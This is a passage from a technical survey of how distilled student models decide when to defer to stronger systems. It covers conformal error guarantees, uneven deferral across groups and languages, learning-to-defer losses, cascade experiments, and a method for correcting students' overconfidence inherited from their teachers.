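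The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate on the answers the system gives will be at most α. This guarantee does not extend to individual answers, and an error means only a mismatch with the labels, which for a distilled student may be the amplified system's own answers.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption by calibrating on the outputs of some chatbots and testing on those of others, and the target was still met in more than 90% of runs. Larger departures can break the guarantee. Retraining the student also requires a new calibration, because the retrained student will assign different confidence to the same inputs.

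Getting enough labels can be hard. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, applied fixed-sequence testing to the multiple-choice interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with α at 5% and δ at 10%. With 300 labelled requests per language, the procedure found an acceptable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and only 11% for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Certifying a stricter error rate of 0.1% with the same δ would take 2,302 answers without a mistake.

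### Uneven effects across groups

A model with a low average error rate can still make many errors on a particular group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed that abstaining can widen the gap between groups. They studied five datasets on which models tend to learn shortcuts, including one where the task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

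On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the inputs raised the second-worst group's accuracy from 77% to 95%, but the worst group's only from 65% to 75%. On CelebA, photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Models that rely on shortcuts make confident errors, so raising the confidence threshold can remove a group's right answers faster than its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how confidence is distributed, this happens whenever the model gets more than half of the group wrong before it abstains on any inputs. Training models to do well on their worst group largely solved the problem, but it required group labels.

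*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in models that predict quantities, and proposed that every group's results should improve as coverage falls. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points to a common cause: models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data.

In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict how pupils will do on maths questions abstained on 19% to 22% of cases regardless of gender. But abstention rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

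Threshold guarantees have the same weakness. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that when the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group prevented this for two of three models on a set of school science questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

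A model can defer more often for some groups than for others, even if errors are rare in every group. Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 requests for a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, to the three multiple-choice interfaces, with a confidence threshold of 90%. gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests itself and 27% of the Javanese ones. Even among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, confidence cleared the threshold more often in English, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap. Javanese speakers may wait slightly longer and get better answers if a stronger model takes the deferred requests, but if the requests go to an overworked support team, they may wait much longer for something the first model had already got right.

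Yao and colleagues reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points by translating every request into English first. In Grimbly's tests on African languages, translation closed only about a quarter of the gap in AUROC on questions of equal difficulty. Even if their confidence had ranked their answers perfectly, the models could have answered only about half of the African-language questions without exceeding their English error rate.

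## Deferring when the stronger system would do better

A student's low confidence in an answer doesn't mean that its teacher would do better. Suppose the student has a 60% chance of being right on input A and the teacher has a 62% chance. On input B, their chances are 80% and 99%. Suppose also that deferring is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated student that defers when its confidence is below 70% hands back A and keeps B. Both decisions are wrong, because deferring adds only 2 points on A and would add 19 on B.

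| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| **Student's chance of being right** | 60% | 80% |
| **Teacher's chance of being right** | 62% | 99% |
| **Teacher's advantage** | 2 points | 19 points |
| **Net gain from deferring** | −3 points | +14 points |
| **Decision with a 70% threshold** | defer | keep |
| **Better decision** | keep | defer |

No other threshold gets both right, because any threshold high enough to hand back B also hands back A.

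A better rule compares the two systems. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that if each call to the stronger model has a fixed cost *c*, the best policy is to defer exactly when

$$P(\text{teacher right} \mid x) - P(\text{student right} \mid x) > c$$

Keeping an input *x* risks the student's error, while deferring it risks the teacher's error and adds *c*, so the rule is to choose the option with the smaller total. Chow's rule is the special case in which the teacher's accuracy is the same on every input. A wrong decision loses the difference between the teacher's advantage and *c*, so mistakes on near-ties hardly matter. In the example, wrongly deferring A loses 3 points and wrongly keeping B loses 14.

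The same rule works with a cap on the number of deferrals instead of a penalty for each one. The inputs with the largest advantages go to the teacher until the cap is reached, which amounts to choosing a value of *c*.

In practice, the teacher's chance of success is hard to estimate without running the teacher, and running it on every input would eliminate the savings from using the distilled model.

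### When confidence alone is enough

A confidence threshold does as well as the comparative rule if the teacher's advantage grows as the student's chance of being right falls. The simplest case is a teacher that is equally accurate on every kind of input, say 95%, because its advantage is then largest where the student is weakest. The condition also holds when the teacher gets worse on harder inputs, as long as the student gets worse faster. This probably explains much of the success of simple thresholds.

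Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the two orderings differ. In one, the stronger model was a specialist. The small network had learned to recognise all the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the larger network had trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the others. The small network's confidence did not indicate whether a picture showed a dog, so deferring whenever confidence fell below a threshold sent the specialist many pictures it was likely to get wrong.

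Noisy labels caused a different problem. The researchers gave random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another dataset, CIFAR-100. Neither network could do better than chance on those classes. The small network had low confidence in its predictions for them, so a confidence threshold wasted deferrals on images that the larger network couldn't classify either.

In the third test, both networks were trained on 500 images from each common class and 50 from each rare one, then tested on an even mix of the classes. The larger network did better on the rare classes, but the small network's confidence didn't fully reflect this.

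In all three situations, a learned rule did better than a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a very small network on labelled examples to predict the stronger model's advantage from the first model's output probabilities. The target was +1 if only the stronger model was right, −1 if only the first model was right, and 0 otherwise. But when both models were generalists, the learned rule gained little or nothing. It also overfitted when the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, which made its advantage harder to predict. If the stronger model's errors follow no pattern the rule can detect, the rule can do no better than ordinary confidence.

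An amplified system could easily outperform the student on only some kinds of tasks. Splitting a long multiplication among copies of the student helps a great deal, but splitting up a question about an obscure fact doesn't help if none of the copies can produce the fact. A student with low confidence in both answers should hand back only the multiplication.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, partly apply the comparative rule. They recalibrate each model by dividing its raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. The small model then answers only if its confidence is at least as high as the large model's average accuracy, so the rule doesn't account for how well the large model would do on the particular input.

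In the opening example, if A and B are equally common, the teacher's average accuracy is 80.5%. Subtracting the 5-point cost gives a threshold of 75.5%, which leads to the same two mistakes as a threshold of 70%. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much such a threshold can lose compared with the best rule based on the same confidence. The limit is the small model's average calibration error plus a term for how much the large model's performance varies with that confidence. Here the calibration error is zero and the second term is 18.5 points, so the limit is 18.5 points. The actual loss averages 8.5 points per input.

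With their method, a cascade from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 26-billion-parameter one averaged 70.4% accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 69.1% for the larger model alone, and avoided about 47% of the calls to the larger model. However, the average number of parameters used per question fell by only 16%, because the smaller model still had to run on every question.

Part of the accuracy gain came from merging the two models' scores on some deferred questions. Without merging, a cascade can beat its stronger model only by keeping answers that the cheaper model gets right and the stronger one would get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found few such answers when a cheap automated grader passed its doubtful cases to a language model, with at most 14 in the best cascade on each set of graded comparisons.

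*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers, whose size depends on a chosen error rate, and defers whenever the set contains more than one answer. This gives better control over errors but doesn't account for whether the next model would do better on that input.

### Training a model with its partner in mind

The comparative rule predates language-model cascades. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" for a model that works with an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor or judge. Its example is a model that is bad at detecting unpigmented melanomas. A model that abstains when its confidence is low would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer anyway.

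Their method trains the model on the errors of the whole system. In slightly simplified notation, it minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\big(\ell(y_i, d_i) + \gamma\big)\Big]$$

where *s* is 1 if the model passes case *i* on and 0 if it answers, *y* is the correct answer, *m* is the model's prediction, *d* is the decision-maker's, ℓ is the loss from a wrong prediction, and γ is a charge for deferring. If the decision-maker's loss is the same in every case, this reduces to ordinary abstention at a fixed price.

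Madras and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, one about reoffending and one about patients' health. The simulated decision-makers were classifiers with a piece of information that the model lacked. In one experiment, the researchers made them less accurate overall than the model by flipping 30% of their predictions for younger defendants, or for men in the health data. The model learned to defer more often in the group where the decision-maker was still reliable, and the best combinations beat both the model and the decision-maker alone. Deferring to a decision-maker with worse average accuracy can therefore improve results if the model defers on the right inputs.

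Training on the system's errors is harder than writing them down. A small change to a network's weights usually leaves the number of errors exactly the same, so gradient descent gets no indication of which way to go. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built one by treating "defer" as an extra class alongside the ordinary answers. For each training example, the loss is

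$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

Here *p* is the network's probability for each option, *y* is the correct answer, and *m* is now the expert's answer. When the expert is wrong, the second term disappears and the network learns the correct answer. When the expert is right, the network can lower its loss by putting probability on either the correct answer or "defer".

If the most likely label is correct with probability η and the expert with probability *q*, the loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of η/(1 + *q*) and "defer" a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*). "Defer" therefore gets the higher probability exactly when the expert is more likely to be right. On input B from the opening example, the label would get 40% and "defer" 50%. On input A, the label would get 37% and "defer" 38%, so the network would defer there too, because this version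 has no penalty for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag explain how to add one.

A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the system's actual errors. Mozannar and Sontag show that a multi-class version of the earlier loss is not consistent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a system trained with it learned never to defer. As training went on, the network's loss on its training images approached zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring never appeared to be the better choice.

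A distilled student may almost memorise its teacher's answers to the inputs used for distillation. It will then seem to need no help on those inputs, so developers should fit, or at least check, the deferral rule on inputs that weren't used for distillation.

Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds because it assumes a model that can represent any function, which a small student can't do. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw a straight line through data from two groups. A classifier trained to fit both groups may fit neither, so if an expert already handles one group perfectly, the classifier should be trained to fit the other.

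In 200 simulated trials, each with 1,000 training examples, training the classifier to take its expert into account gave 6.4 points higher system accuracy, on average, than training it alone and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's. The gain depended on switching off the part of the loss that made the classifier learn cases its expert got right. With that part left in, the classifier was still trained to fit every case.

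Specialising in this way makes a distilled student less useful whenever the teacher isn't available. In iterated amplification, it could also weaken the teacher, because a student that has stopped learning to answer certain questions can't help the amplified system built from it answer them.

### Adding deferral to a finished student

Two-stage methods leave the student unchanged and train only the rule for handing inputs over. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) justifies this on practical grounds: retraining the predictor is often too expensive or slow. The learned rules of Jitkrittum and colleagues are also two-stage methods.

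*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) works out how much accuracy is lost by freezing the student. Suppose that on some kind of input the frozen student is right 70% of the time, the teacher 85%, and the best possible student 90%. The best deferral rule sends these inputs to the teacher and gets 85%, so freezing the student loses 5 points. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, freezing loses nothing, because the input should go to the teacher anyway. Freezing therefore loses little accuracy where the teacher is much better than the student, and that advantage is presumably why the developers chose to distil the teacher.

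Much of the theoretical work since 2020 has been about better surrogate losses. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) added a second requirement, realisable consistency, which means that minimising the loss should find a student and deferral rule that make no errors whenever the allowed class contains such a pair. Earlier consistent losses could miss that pair. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) identified losses with both properties, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) developed stronger guarantees for choosing among several experts, in both one-stage and two-stage settings.

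Work in 2026 has moved towards more complicated settings. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who come and go, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers systems that can also give the chosen expert extra information. But practice seems to lag behind the theory. According to *EpiArb* (2026), most confidence-based systems still try to predict the first model's errors. EpiArb instead uses the first model's internals to find the low-confidence inputs where the slower model will correct the first model's answer.

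In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that must learn when to defer while in use. The experts it defers to have limited time, so each deferred question makes later ones wait longer. The best policy here is to defer when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from adding another question to the queue. If a handover is a tenth as bad as an error when the queue is short, the model should defer when its chance of answering correctly is below 90%. If a handover is four tenths as bad when the queue is long, the threshold drops to 60%.

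The model gets feedback only on questions it hands over, once an expert has answered them. A few lucky answers at one level of confidence could therefore make the system stop deferring there, and it would never collect the evidence to correct itself. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until they have enough expert answers. However, they assume the experts are always right, so their method doesn't show where a fallible teacher is weak.

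Using the teacher's answers as the correct answers in distillation can introduce the unnoticed assumption that the teacher is always right. The teacher's apparent advantage on an input then equals the student's chance of disagreeing with it, so a rule meant to compare the two systems again depends only on the student's confidence. Learning where the teacher is weak requires some inputs with answers from an independent source.

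Predicting a teacher's errors may not require many independently checked answers. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had correct labels for all their images but a simulated human's answers for only some. They trained a network on 5,000 images to predict the human's errors, then used its predictions to fill in the missing information for 50,000 others. The resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the simulated human alone and 95.1% for a system that compared confidence scores. A developer who has plenty of teacher answers but only a few thousand that have been independently checked could try the same method, though errors on open-ended questions will probably be harder to predict than errors on small photographs.

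### Two AUROCs

The usual AUROC measures how well a student's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows that what matters in a cascade is both this separation and how well the same confidence predicts whether the stronger model will be right.

Suppose a two-model cascade hands over its least confident answers first. At each deferral rate, one can compare its accuracy with that of a cascade handing over the same number at random. The gain, averaged over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%, is

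$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \;-\; \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. *A*₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence for its own correctness, and *A*₂ is the AUROC of that same confidence for the second model's correctness.

The proof ranks the questions by the first model's confidence, from lowest to highest, and uses ρ for a question's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The cascade defers a question at every deferral rate above ρ, which is a share 1 − ρ of all the rates, while random deferral defers it half the time on average. The difference is ½ − ρ. Multiplying this by the change in correctness when the second model answers, and averaging over all the questions, gives two covariances with ρ. When answers are either right or wrong, each covariance equals π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½).

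For example, suppose a student is right 70% of the time, its teacher is right 85% of the time, and the student's confidence has an AUROC of 0.8 for predicting whether its own answers are correct. If its confidence is unrelated to the teacher's correctness, *A*₂ is 0.5, the second term is zero, and the average gain over random deferral is 6.3 points. If its confidence predicts the teacher's correctness equally well, with an AUROC of 0.8, the gain drops to 2.5 points, because the student's confidence identifies hard questions but much less reliably identifies which of them the teacher can solve.

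The identity averages over every deferral rate, including ones that nobody would use, and it compares cascades that defer equally often but may not cost the same. It can't be used to choose the best threshold for a particular budget. But it explains why a better AUROC on the student's own answers may do little to improve the whole system.

Bouchard then tested cascades built from eight language models, ranging from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o. The five benchmarks covered exam questions, trivia, short factual questions, mathematics and programming. Bouchard used nine scores to decide when to defer. Five came directly from token probabilities. Two came from simple models trained to predict whether the current answer was correct, and the other two came from models trained to predict the next model's advantage, the same target that Jitkrittum and colleagues had used.

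For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard chose the models and thresholds that did best on half the questions and tested them on the other half. Two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, averaged over budgets and 50 random splits of the questions. Three of the nine scores are useful to compare. One is an untrained measure of how concentrated the token probabilities are. The other two use the same numerical representation of the question and answer but were trained to predict different things.

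| Gain over best single model (points) | Token probabilities | Predicted correctness | Predicted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU (exam questions)** | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| **TriviaQA** | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| **MATH** | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| **SimpleQA (short facts)** | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | 7.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Predicting the advantage worked better than predicting correctness on four benchmarks and about equally well on MMLU, which is good evidence for the comparative rule. However, the untrained score beat both trained ones on MMLU and SimpleQA, so choosing the right quantity to predict doesn't make up for predicting it poorly. Developers with little labelled data may do better with a plain threshold.

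### Longer chains

In Bouchard's experiments, allowing a cascade to use more than two models usually didn't improve accuracy. Bouchard allowed up to three, four or five models, with nine scores and five benchmarks each time, and compared the results with the best two-model cascades. In 118 of the 135 comparisons, average accuracy on the test questions didn't improve. The largest improvement was 0.43 points, and with one of the learned scores, allowing five models lowered accuracy on SimpleQA by 4.5 points.

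Some of this was overfitting, because a longer chain offers more combinations of models and thresholds, and some will look good by luck. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting couldn't reduce the gain, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

To see whether better confidence scores would help, Bouchard replaced the real ones with simulated scores that had an AUROC of 0.9. The real scores in the selected two-model cascades had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. The simulated scores initially reflected only whether the current model was right. Bouchard then made them depend increasingly on how many of the other models got the question wrong, while keeping the AUROC for the current model's answers at 0.9. The table compares the results without this dependence to those with the largest feasible dependence.

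| | AUROC for the later answer | Gain over random deferral (points) | Gain from allowing a third model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 | 0.81 → −0.15 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 | 1.07 → −0.04 |
| **MATH** | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 | 0.44 → −0.05 |
| **SimpleQA** | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 | 0.57 → −0.08 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

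When the scores reflected only the current model's correctness, adding a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit disappeared once the scores also reflected difficulty shared by the models. On MATH and SimpleQA, deferring by confidence then became worse than deferring at random, despite the AUROC of 0.9. The questions the current model was least confident about were so hard that the later models usually failed them too.

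Zhang and colleagues got a more favourable result for long chains on ImageNet. They always ended with the same large network and added smaller ones in front of it. Going from two models to four cut the average computation by 39% and lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 86.1%. With five or more models, computation rose again and accuracy kept falling. But their two-model cascade used the weakest small network in the set, and, unlike Bouchard, they didn't search for the best pair at each budget. Two models with a better first one might have achieved much of the same reduction.

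Iterated amplification offers an obvious way to build a long chain. A question could go from the student to an amplified system that makes a few calls, then to one that makes hundreds. Developers could also keep students from earlier rounds as first steps that use less compute. Bouchard's results suggest starting with one well-chosen handover and adding another step only if it helps on fresh questions. Extra steps did worst when the same questions were hard for each system, which is likely with related students.

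The experiments don't rule out longer chains, though. Bouchard tested separately developed models, none of which was an amplified version of another. The most accurate model on each benchmark cost about 5 to 51 times as much per question as the cheapest. Bouchard varied the prices of six of the eight models but kept the cheapest and most expensive at their original prices. An amplified system that makes thousands of calls could cost thousands of times as much as its student, and a middle step might then save a lot of money even if it solved only a small share of the deferred questions.

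The number of models in a cascade also need not match the number of training rounds. A developer could run twenty rounds of amplification and distillation, discard the first nineteen students, and deploy only the last one with its amplified system. Bouchard's experiments compared ways of combining finished models, so they aren't evidence about how many rounds are worth running.

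## Whether a student inherits a sound sense of its own limits

A deferral rule needs a student whose confidence tracks its own chances of being right, but a distilled student learns mostly by imitating its teacher. Research on distillation long concentrated on accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) drew attention to fidelity, or how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, and found high fidelity extremely difficult to achieve, even after many changes to the training. A student can therefore do well on new inputs without being uncertain on the same ones as its teacher. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, compares a large teacher with its small student and concludes that distillation does not necessarily pass on calibration.

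Higher fidelity wouldn't be enough, though, because the teacher's confidence describes the teacher's chances of being right, and the student's are usually lower.

### Copying certainty without its grounds

The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* explains what goes wrong when a model imitates someone who has more knowledge than it does. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask common-sense questions, so a model trained on this person's behaviour rarely asks them either, although it needs the answers more often. In effect, it guesses the missing facts and acts as confidently as if it had looked them up, and its output doesn't show that it guessed. If the model has more knowledge than the person, it asks needless questions, which is wasteful but usually less dangerous.

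Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions using hints that the student will never see. It is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer. Without the hints, the student is right only 60% of the time, but it has learned to report 95% confidence too. If the student defers only when its confidence is below 90%, it never defers, even on the 400 questions it gets wrong.

Suppose also that the student is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If its confidence reflected this, then with the same threshold it would answer the easier 500 questions, making 50 errors, and send back the other 500, on which it would have made 350. Recalibration can't recover this distinction from a student that always reports 95%, because every answer would still have the same confidence.

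An amplified system is probably in the same position as the teacher with hints. It may start with the same question as its student, but it makes many calls and has all the sub-answers in its context by the time it answers, while the student has only one call. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described below used an amplified system as the teacher. The essay supports it with the example of a person who is good at mental arithmetic and so rarely pays a small fee to use a calculator. A model that imitates this person but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even though both see the same problem.

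The first implementation of iterated amplification has the same weakness. Its amplified system gave a question mark when it couldn't settle on an answer, so a student that learned to predict the question marks was learning its teacher's limits rather than its own.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme version of the problem. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training adjusts its probability for each token towards the teacher's. In the versions tested, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains helpful material, such as a correct solution. Each answer ends with a stated confidence, so training also moves the student's confidence towards the teacher's. A teacher that can see the solution puts nearly all its probability on a confidence close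 to 100%.

The researchers prove three results about this arrangement:

1. If the extra material affects the teacher's chance of being right, the student can't work out that chance from the question alone. Suppose the teacher is right 95% of the time with a good hint and 25% with a bad one, and half the hints are good. The student can't see which kind the teacher got, so its best estimate is always 60%. This leaves an average squared error of 0.35², or about 0.12, however long the training lasts.
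2. The extra material makes the teacher's reasoning more predictable. If *A* is the reasoning, *X* the question and *Z* the extra material, the teacher's remaining uncertainty is

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

   where *H* is entropy and *I* is the information that *Z* adds. If four lines of reasoning are equally likely, the entropy is two bits. A hint that rules out three of them reduces it to zero, and training pushes the student towards the same certainty without the hint.
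3. Choosing helpful material biases the target upwards. If developers keep only the good hints in the example, the teacher is right 95% of the time, 35 percentage points more often than the student.

The last result follows almost directly from the assumption that the material helps. But it also carries over most easily to iterated amplification, because an amplified system is only worth imitating if it is right more often than its student. The other two results rely on a measure of information that ignores computational effort. Sub-answers worked out entirely from the question may add no information by this measure, however useful they are, so the calculator argument applies better to an amplified system.

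### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's record

The researchers' repair leaves the reasoning part of the training alone and changes only the confidence the student learns to state:

1. The student answers each training question several times without the extra material, and a checker marks the answers.
2. The share of right answers becomes the target. A student that gets five out of eight right should report 62.5%.
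3. This figure overwrites the stated confidence both in the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt.
4. Distillation then continues as usual, with new attempts as the student improves.

Eight attempts were enough in practice. With only one, the target is always 0% or 100%, so the student never trains on an intermediate value. Some distillation methods already generate these attempts, so the repair adds little work beyond checking them. Once trained, the student produces both its answer and its confidence in one attempt, which avoids the repeated sampling that makes agreement between answers compute-intensive to measure.

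Zhang and colleagues tested the repair on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In one task, the models answered multiple-choice chemistry questions. In the other, they chose a software tool and filled in the right inputs. The table gives results for distillation from worked demonstrations. "Ranking" is the probability that a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties, so a ranking score of *s* means an AUROC between *s* and (1 + *s*)/2.

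| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, chemistry: original** | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 0.307 |
| **Distilled** | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 0.387 |
| **Distilled with repair** | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 0.599 |
| **Qwen, tools: original** | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 | 0.396 |
| **Distilled** | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| **Distilled with repair** | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 | 0.555 |
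| **Olmo, chemistry: original** | 33.8% | 83.1% | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| **Distilled** | 45.2% | 88.2% | 0.429 | 0.397 |
| **Distilled with repair** | 44.8% | 52.9% | 0.176 | 0.568 |
| **Olmo, tools: original** | 54.4% | 91.1% | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| **Distilled** | 67.6% | 98.1% | 0.304 | 0.503 |
| **Distilled with repair** | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.177 | 0.580 |

Ordinary distillation raised Qwen's accuracy on chemistry from 31.0% to 49.1% and its mean confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, calibration error fell from 0.587 to 0.486. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed for both models on both tasks in the researchers' own figures, although they write that distillation widens it. Both models were badly overconfident before distillation, and it made them more accurate but no less confident.

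Discrimination improved in two cases and got worse in the other two. The worst result was Qwen's 0.085 on tool use, where its AUROC can't have been higher than 0.54, barely better than chance. Nearly all its confidence scores were at or close to 100%, so no threshold could have picked out many of its errors.

The repair improved calibration and ranking in all four cases, with little or no loss of accuracy. In one test, a user asked for a Bible verse, and both versions of the student made a faulty request that included optional settings they should have left out. The ordinary student gave its request 100% confidence, while the repaired one gave its request 10%, low enough that almost any threshold would have sent it to a stronger system.

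The repaired students still had faults. On chemistry, Qwen's confidence averaged 38.2%, but it was right half the time, so a threshold set by Chow's formula would send back more questions than necessary. On tool use, its average confidence was within a percentage point of its accuracy, but only because overconfidence on some answers offset underconfidence on others, and its calibration error was 0.228. The improvement in ranking also disappeared when Qwen was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry.

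Another method takes its hints from the student's own successful attempts. With it, ordinary distillation already brought Qwen to 80.6% accuracy on chemistry. The repair reduced calibration error only slightly, from 0.157 to 0.141, but raised the ranking score from 0.571 to 0.669, so most of its benefit for deferral does not show up in the calibration error.

One limitation is that every attempt at a question gets the same confidence target, whether or not that attempt succeeded. In Finlay and colleagues' terms, this teaches the kind of confidence a model could have before starting work. A student that notices a failed check halfway through a sum gets no credit for lowering its confidence.

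The repair also needs a way to mark the student's answers. Where there is no checker, the researchers suggest counting how often the student agrees with the answer the teacher gave with its extra material. On Qwen's chemistry questions, this worked nearly as well as a checker, with a calibration error of 0.271 and a ranking score of 0.577. It would suit iterated amplification, where the amplified system's answers are already available. However, it would count agreement as success even when student and teacher were both wrong.

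Iterated amplification may carry a further risk because it distils repeatedly. After ordinary distillation on chemistry and then on tool use, Qwen's ranking score on tool use was 0.000, meaning that it almost never gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one. With the repair, the score was 0.510. The two rounds covered different tasks, so this result only roughly indicates what many rounds on similar tasks would do.

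The researchers propose using repaired students as the first model in a cascade but haven't tested this. Their example student, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time and reported about 30% confidence on average. That is more useful than the 100% it reported after ordinary distillation, but it is far too low, and a cascade that used that figure unadjusted could make many unnecessary calls to the larger model.

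### Why image classifiers do better

Studies of image classifiers seem to show the opposite. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled several large networks into a small one, MobileNet, training it on blends of two images. On CIFAR-100, a well-calibrated teacher produced a fairly well-calibrated student, while an overconfident or underconfident teacher produced a student with the same bias. Trained without a teacher, MobileNet was right 81.1% of the time but had a mean confidence of 95.3%.

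Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, found a similar pattern with a language model as the teacher. They trained a student classifier with 86 million parameters on algebra problems with five possible answers each. They compared ordinary distillation from the teacher's output probabilities with distillation from a probe, a small network trained to predict the correct answers from the teacher's internal activations.

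| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ConvNeXt-Large (images)** | 92.2% | 91.9% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| **ResNet152V2 (images)** | 82.6% | 88.7% | 84.1% | 88.9% |
| **ConvNeXt-Tiny (images)** | 82.0% | 79.1% | 81.1% | 77.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (algebra)** | 44.7% | 74.5% | 26.6% | 48% |
| **Probe on Qwen2.5-7B (algebra)** | 50.3% | 52% | 29.4% | 35.5% |

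In most of these rows, the student's confidence fell along with its accuracy, unlike the confidence that language models stated after on-policy distillation. This is probably because these students learned the teacher's probabilities for the possible answers, while the language models learned the confidence score the teacher gave its own answer.

Suppose a student can't distinguish between 100 blurred photographs. The teacher detects more detail and correctly labels 60 of them "cat" and 40 "dog", each with 99% probability. The usual distillation loss is lowest when the student gives the average of the teacher's probabilities, which is about 60% for "cat". The student will then answer "cat" every time with 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time, so its answer probabilities account for the detail it can't detect. If it had instead learned to state the teacher's confidence, it would report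 99% for every photograph, despite being right only 60% of the time.

The direction of the loss also matters. The on-policy methods that Zhang and colleagues tested use the reverse form of the usual divergence, for which the best fit is a weighted geometric mean. In the same example, the student would give "cat" a probability of 71%, so this kind of training can make even answer probabilities too sharp.

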